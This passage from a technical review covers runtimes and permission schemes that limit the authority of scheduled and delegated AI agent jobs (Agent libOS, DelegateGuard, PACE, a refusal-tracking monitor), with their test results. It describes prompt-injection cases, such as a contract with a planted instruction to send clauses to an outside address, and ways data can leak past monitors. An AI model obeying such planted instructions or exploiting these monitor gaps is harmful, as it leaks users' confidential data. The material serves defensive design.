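With periodic re-authorization, a person decides whether to renew, narrow or end each job. It is the only one of these methods that can establish whether anyone still wants the job, but it takes up attention. An owner who reviews 40 jobs every quarter makes 160 decisions a year, enough to make careless approval likely.

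Evidence from past runs could make these reviews shorter. Under Silverlock's proposal, the system suggests removing a permission that many successful runs never used, or adding one when refusals keep causing legitimate work to fail. A person decides, and the change applies only to future runs. Silverlock warns against relying too heavily on the record, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. An unused permission may also exist for a rare emergency. For example, a job that emails people only when their meetings clash might go for months without using its email tool.

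Most jobs could combine these methods. The host can check current rights and issue a new credential for every run, and it can set an end date where the purpose has one. Regular review by a person is worthwhile mainly for jobs that pay, delete or publish. Permission for the office's morning post about meetings can probably renew automatically and indefinitely, because the worst result is a wrong message in a chat. The owner of a job that pays refunds should review it every few months, with a list of what it has paid and enough notice that it doesn't stop during a busy week.

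## Agent libOS and DelegateGuard: runtimes that bind authority to stored tools and delegated work

The tools in a scheduled job usually come from the host or an outside server, but some agents also write their own tools and save them for later runs. A stored list of tool names doesn't control these tools well, because leaving a new tool off the list makes it unusable, while adding it doesn't limit what its code can do. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that instead limits access to the underlying files, services and other resources that any tool has to reach.

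### Visible tools and permitted operations

Agent libOS runs each agent as a process with its own identity, memory and list of tools. Each process also holds Capabilities, each naming a resource, such as a folder or one function of an online service, and what the process may do with it. The tool list determines what the model can request, and the Capabilities help determine which requests succeed. An agent can add to its tool list by writing a tool or loading a skill, but this never gives it a Capability for an existing resource.

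The host can also give a task a Task Authority Manifest, a ceiling that the agent's processes can lower but not raise. An operation goes ahead only if it meets six conditions:

1. The process is still active.
2. It holds a Capability for the operation.
3. The operation is within the task's ceiling.
4. A fixed policy or a person approves it.
5. The process has enough of its budget left.
6. The request goes through one of the runtime's own controlled operations.

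Meeting one condition can't make up for failing another. A person's approval, for example, doesn't replace a missing Capability.

Let C(t) be what the process's Capabilities allow at time t, and M what the ceiling allows. The process can do at most C(t) ∩ M. If the host sets M to the creating session's profile, this bound has the same form as S ∩ L(t), the effective profile under the rule for automations.

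The host has to write the manifest explicitly to get this result. Otherwise the runtime creates one from the process's starting Capabilities, which limits what the model can later request but not what the host can later grant. An explicit manifest restricts outside effects only if it includes a list of permitted ones, and an empty list forbids them all. In an older format an empty list meant no restriction, and the runtime preserves that meaning when it converts old records.

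Data has to pass a separate check. The runtime labels data by source and sensitivity and compares the labels with the destination's clearance, which the host sets. For some destinations, a person can approve a single release of one exact piece of sensitive data. An unattended job has nobody to give that approval, so it can send such data only to destinations that the host has already cleared.

The runtime also keeps detailed records of what each process did, but it never treats a record as permission. For example, a log entry showing that the owner approved an email on Monday can't authorize another email on Tuesday.

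### A self-written tool, from creation to a call after a restart

Suppose the office assistant runs on Agent libOS, and the process that handles the guest's morning job has Capabilities only for the calendar and the group chat. On Monday the agent writes a tool that finds clashing meetings and emails the people involved.

The runtime adds the tool to the process's list and stores its source code, a hash of the code and its description. It rejects code that imports other code, but the agent can still write a tool that tries to send email. Adding the tool doesn't change the process's Capabilities.

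When the agent calls the tool, the code runs in Deno, a program for running JavaScript and TypeScript. The code can reach the runtime only through a function called `libos.syscall`. The runtime checks the format of each request and passes it to the same controlled operations that built-in tools use, where the six conditions apply. The tool can read the calendar, but its email request fails because the process has no Capability for email.

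That night the computer restarts. Before accepting new work, the runtime deals with interrupted operations and the permissions reserved for them, restores the registered tools, and then resumes supervised tasks. The order matters because an interrupted action may have reserved a single-use permission. The runtime returns that permission to the process if the action never started, but treats it as used if the action may already have happened.

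If the crash came while the job was posting to the chat, the runtime has a record that it was about to contact the chat service but none of the result. It marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't post again. A scheduler that repeated unfinished work might post twice, and a repeated refund would matter much more than a repeated message.

The tool's code survives the restart, but most of what the agent keeps in memory is lost unless a checkpoint, a saved copy of the process, includes it. When someone starts a new process from a checkpoint, the runtime removes any permission that has expired or been revoked since the checkpoint was saved.

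On Tuesday the runtime checks the tool's requests again. If the owner has withdrawn access to the calendar, the tool can no longer read it. If the owner has instead given the process access to email, Monday's tool can now send email, unless an explicit ceiling excludes that permission. The permissions belong to the process, and Zhang doesn't describe a separate profile for each tool. To follow the rule for automations, the host would have to set the ceiling when it creates the job.

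The tool also belongs to the process that registered it. A process can wait for a timer, so one that slept until seven would still have the tool. A scheduler that started a new process each morning would have to carry the tool over, for example in a checkpoint.

Agent libOS supervises long tasks through Task Runs. In the first version, a Task Run can automatically handle only one kind of change to an agent's tools or skills: loading a skill as a single, separate step. After any other such change, presumably including the registration of a new tool, the run waits for an operator. This is cautious, but an overnight job that creates a tool might then sit idle until someone notices.

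### What the Agent libOS tests measured

The main safety test used 33 scripted tasks, so it measured the runtime's checks rather than a model's judgement. Some tasks registered and ran self-written tools. Zhang compared the full runtime with versions that each lacked one protection and with three much simpler designs.

| Version | Tasks that stayed safe | Unauthorized effects | Permitted actions wrongly refused |
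|---|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Child processes' permissions not narrowed | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |
| Processes' memory not kept separate | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| No approval check at the controlled operation | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
| Direct tool calls | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Confirmation before tool calls | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
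| Blocking by tool category | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |

The evidence for the individual protections is limited. Narrowing a child's permissions prevented only one unauthorized effect, and removing the approval check caused no unauthorized effects, though one task then failed. The simple designs did much worse, but Zhang built them for this comparison, so their scores can't be applied to other products.

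In the recovery tests, the runtime worked through 1,000 unfinished operations in a history of 100,000, and it passed all six tests that crashed it at different points. Zhang also ran 12 tasks with a real model, and all finished safely. In one kind of task, the agent had to ignore a planted instruction, take in a new request after a restart and issue exactly one partial refund. These runs used one model and few tasks, so they can't show how often the system would fail in ordinary use.

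Zhang reports no result for calling a self-written tool after a restart, and none of the tests involved starting a job at a set time. A Task Run also isn't a scheduler, so any claim about scheduled jobs is an inference from the design.

In the tests, the checks didn't wrongly refuse any actions, but the tests didn't measure how much the checks slow an agent down. Another experiment compared showing the model every tool at the start with showing it a short list that it could extend. The short list reduced the text sent to the model by 32% but raised the average number of model calls from 3.67 to 6.60. With each version, 13 of 15 runs were fully correct. The agent had the same authority in both versions.

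An owner who uses Agent libOS has to trust the host software, the operating system, the database and the people who approve requests. The connected services also have to behave as the host expects. The runtime isn't a full sandbox, because if a process has permission to run an ordinary program, that program can use the host account's access without being checked against the six conditions.

### DelegateGuard: a grant for each piece of delegated work

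A scheduled job resembles work that one agent delegates to another, because in both cases a later worker acts on someone else's authority and must not gain more than it was given. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each worker a grant that names its holder, the purpose, the permitted operations, the labels of the data the worker may use and the destinations it may send data to. The grant also limits how many more times agents may delegate the work.

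In DelegateGuard, a trusted program called the adapter creates the first grant from the user's request. An agent can give a worker a narrower grant, but it can't add an operation, label or destination that its own grant lacks. This resembles adding caveats to a macaroon, except that DelegateGuard keeps all the grants in a central table. When someone revokes a grant, every grant derived from it stops working too.

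In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent delegates the formatting to a worker. The contract contains a planted instruction to send its restrictive clauses to an outside web address. DelegateGuard checks the legitimate action and the planted one against the worker's grant as follows.

| Condition | Worker's grant | Send the summary to the user | Send the clauses to the outside address |
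|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The formatting worker | Passes | Passes |
| Purpose | Formatting the contract summary | Passes | Passes |
| Operation | Transform or send | Passes | Passes |
| Data label | Confidential contract text | Passes | Passes |
| Destination | The reply to the user | Passes | Fails |
| Line of grants | Every grant above it still active | Passes | Passes |
| Decision | | Allowed | Denied |

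The worker is permitted to handle the confidential clauses and to send data, so a check on the tool alone would have allowed both actions, which differ only in their destination.

If the user cancels the whole task, even sending the summary fails, because the grant above the worker's is no longer active. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that many agent systems queue work, so a worker may start after someone has cancelled its task. A scheduler has the same problem over a longer period.

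A scheduler also has to distinguish cancelling a task from closing a chat. Revoking the guest's grant when the guest left would stop the morning job, but leaving the whole grant active would let other unfinished work from that chat keep its authority too. One solution would be a new grant for the job alone, no broader than the guest's, which the owner could revoke separately. The prototype has no expiry dates, although the paper notes that a deployment could add them.

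### How DelegateGuard performed

The prototype blocked all 45 scripted attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. This mainly confirms that the program follows its own rules, because each attack clearly broke one of them. A larger test on 517,401 emails from the energy company Enron used labels and destinations, not the meaning of the messages, so it mostly showed that the software could handle the volume.

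The researchers also planted an attacker's instructions for two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. In longer conversations with Qwen, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. All 45 runs without an attack still finished.

All nine leaks came from a code-review task in which the agent was supposed to post a public comment. DelegateGuard checks where a message goes and the labels on its data, but not what the message contains. The paper proves that no monitor of this kind can stop a secret from leaving through a permitted destination that outsiders can read. Such a monitor can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that contains a secret if both have the same holder, purpose, operation, labels and destination, so if it allows the first,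 it must also allow the second.

The office's group chat is a destination of this kind. As with *ChainCaps*, keeping private appointments out of it depends on correct labels. In the design, the service that supplies the data attaches the labels, but in the harder tests the monitor accepted those the worker declared, and a compromised worker could leave them off. The host would therefore have to track the labels itself through the model's summary of the day.

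A filter that looked for the secret text stopped every leak in the harder tests, but it also blocked four of five legitimate actions. A plain list of permitted destinations allowed leaks in the same three of 26 attacks as DelegateGuard. Ten other attacks used either a revoked task or the wrong data with a permitted destination. DelegateGuard's grants blocked all ten, while the plain list blocked none.

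Each decision took about one or two microseconds. Creating the right grants is probably harder. When the researchers added one outside address to the first grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 scripted attacks succeeded. A badly specified purpose blocked all 45 legitimate actions. A firm also has to trust the adapter, the labels and the monitor, and route every action through the monitor. Unlike Conflux, DelegateGuard doesn't check the rights of everyone whose text influenced an action.

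The tests covered work that continued after a cancellation, but not scheduled runs. They therefore provide some direct support on revocation, but the rest of the case for using DelegateGuard with stored jobs is inference.

### PACE: a permission with an expiry date

*PACE* limits each permission's purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration, and how far agents can delegate it. Model-written text can't widen these permissions. A second check traces data from protected or untrusted sources and looks for a way to stop it from causing a harmful effect, usually by blocking the call.

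A permission with an expiry time could outlast the session, but the tests don't show that one does. The prototype checks whether a permission is current only within one running process. The paper specifies a version with durable records, single-use tokens and crash recovery, but the researchers didn't evaluate that version or test scheduled runs.

The host would still have to store Monday's permission as the job's creation profile, even if it saved the guest's request and rebuilt the permission from it every morning. PACE also builds permissions from the organization's policy and the tool descriptions, so if these had become looser since Monday, the rebuilt permission could be broader than the original.

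In tests on eight sets of agent tasks with three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. In the AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's model, the success rate of the most effective group of attacks fell from 100% to 8.11%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 73.77% to 72.05%. Completion never fell by more than 2.92 percentage points across the full test sets. But on a separate group of 60 tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark, it fell from 66.7% to 33.3%, so PACE can greatly reduce completion for some kinds of work.

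The tested version was also less strict than the one covered by the paper's main proofs. It could allow some low-impact calls that had failed the authorization check, and could alter a call and run it without checking it again. Both versions depend on the program that turns requests into permissions, accurate descriptions of each tool's effects, and correct labels for data sources. Every relevant call must also go through PACE.

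### What an agent can learn from a refusal

Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that a refused call can leak information. Suppose a planted instruction tells an agent to read a password file, and the host returns "permission denied" instead of "file not found". The agent then has evidence that the file exists and can disclose this in an email without having read the file.

Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor keeps a graph of where an agent's data came from and adds each refusal to it. It then links the refusal to the next tool call, which it treats as possibly influenced by it. In three attack scenarios, none of which involved a scheduled run, the monitor blocked every attack, while a simpler method of tracking data missed them all. The policy check added less than a millisecond.

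Chinaei defines the graph for a single agent session and leaves delegation tokens between agents for future work. A job that starts the next morning would presumably have a new graph. If Tuesday's run saved a note about a refusal and Wednesday's run posted that note, nothing would link the post to the refusal unless the host had kept the old graph.

The design trusts the monitor, the agent's code, the operator's instructions and the user, and it doesn't defend against a malicious user. It gives a user's message more trust than tool output. If the host delivered the guest's stored prompt as the owner's message, the monitor would therefore give it too much trust from the start.

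The monitor could also obstruct a well-behaved job. After the owner withdraws access to the calendar, the agent may try to read it, get a refusal and then post that the day's meetings aren't available. The monitor could flag that post because it is the next call after the refusal and reveals information about it. Chinaei accepts that the method may flag harmless calls. An owner who wants to hear about failed jobs would have to permit such messages explicitly, perhaps with fixed wording that omits the reason for the failure.
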